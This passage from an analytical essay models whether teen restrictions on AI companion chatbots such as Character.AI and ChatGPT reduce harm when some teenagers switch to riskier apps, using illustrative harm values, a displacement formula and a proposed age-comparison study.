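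Suppose *h0* is 10, *h1* is 6 and *h2* is 16. The policy then reduces harm if fewer than 40% of teenagers move. If 20% move, average harm falls from 10 to 8. If 50% move, it rises to 11. Other invented values give very different limits:

| Assumption | *h0* | *h1* | *h2* | Largest share that can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 6 | 16 | 40% |
| The policy helps only a little | 10 | 9 | 16 | 14% |
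| The alternative is far more dangerous | 10 | 6 | 46 | 10% |
| The alternative is as harmful as the original service | 10 | 6 | 10 | 100% |

The last row resembles a move from Character.AI to Replika. If the new app is no worse than the old one, displacement can reduce or eliminate the policy's benefit but cannot make teenagers worse off on average. This leaves out the distress of losing the first companion, which should be counted in *h2* for teenagers who move and in *h1* for those who don't.

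ChatGPT is closer to a combination of the second and third rows. In the largest study using simulated teenagers, an instruction with teen rules cut one OpenAI model's failures in acute situations by about a fifth, though the difference could be due to chance. Suppose teen rules cut GPT-5.5's failure rate in the test by Liao and colleagues by the same proportion, from 17% to about 13%, and teenagers who leave ChatGPT switch to Replika, which has a failure rate of 77%. The rules would then increase harm if they caused more than about 6% of teenagers to leave.

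That 6% is only a rough guide. It uses the share of bad conversations as a measure of harm, combines results for different models and leaves out any benefit from parental alerts. Still, it is a reason for a company with a relatively safe chatbot to be careful about rules that annoy teenagers without protecting them much. A ban on careful fiction about suicide could be one of those rules, but a better response to hints of danger gives teenagers little reason to leave.

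None of the quantities in the formula is known for an actual policy. Safety tests give a rough ranking of some products, which helps with *h0* and *h2*, but they do not measure injuries or deaths. To estimate *h1*, researchers would need to know how teenagers fare after a restriction. *s* is missing for both Character.AI and Meta. The companies know how many accounts they restricted, though, and firms that measure app use could estimate how many of those teenagers opened another product.

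### Teenagers who turn to people, or to nothing

Some teenagers who lose a chatbot do not replace it with another. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that, before the ban, teenagers often left Character.AI once they had new social contacts. Others left because they regretted the time they had spent there, or because new filters had made the chats frustrating. One complained that the filters had started blocking even hugs.

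These teenagers chose to leave, and many already had something better to do. A ban also removes teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who kept using companions heavily spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being. If the companion was taking the place of friends, ending the chats could help. But people may also use companions more because they are already lonely, and a ban would end their chats without giving them friends.

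To include this group in the formula, let *b* be the share of teenagers who turn to people or to nothing, and *h3* their average harm. The share who can move to the riskier app without cancelling the benefit becomes (*h0* − *h1* + *b* × (*h1* − *h3*))/(*h2* − *h1*). Suppose *b* is 30% in the starting example. If most of this group find support from people and *h3* is 4, the limit rises from 40% to 46%. If most are left without support and *h3* is 12, it falls to 22%.

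A company can influence *h3* more easily than it can stop other developers from recruiting its users. Character.AI could have arranged for teenagers who had recently mentioned self-harm to talk to a counsellor before their chats ended, which is close to what Torney wanted. A teenager who is given a list of resources still has to contact someone themselves.

Researchers could still estimate what the ban did by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds who used Character.AI in October 2025. The groups are close in age, but only the 17-year-olds were due to lose their chats. Researchers could use phone records, shared with the participants' consent, to see which apps each group used before and after 25 November. They would also have to ask participants about time with friends, contact with clinicians and self-harm, because they couldn't tell from app records whether a teenager had found someone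 to talk to or had stopped talking to anyone.
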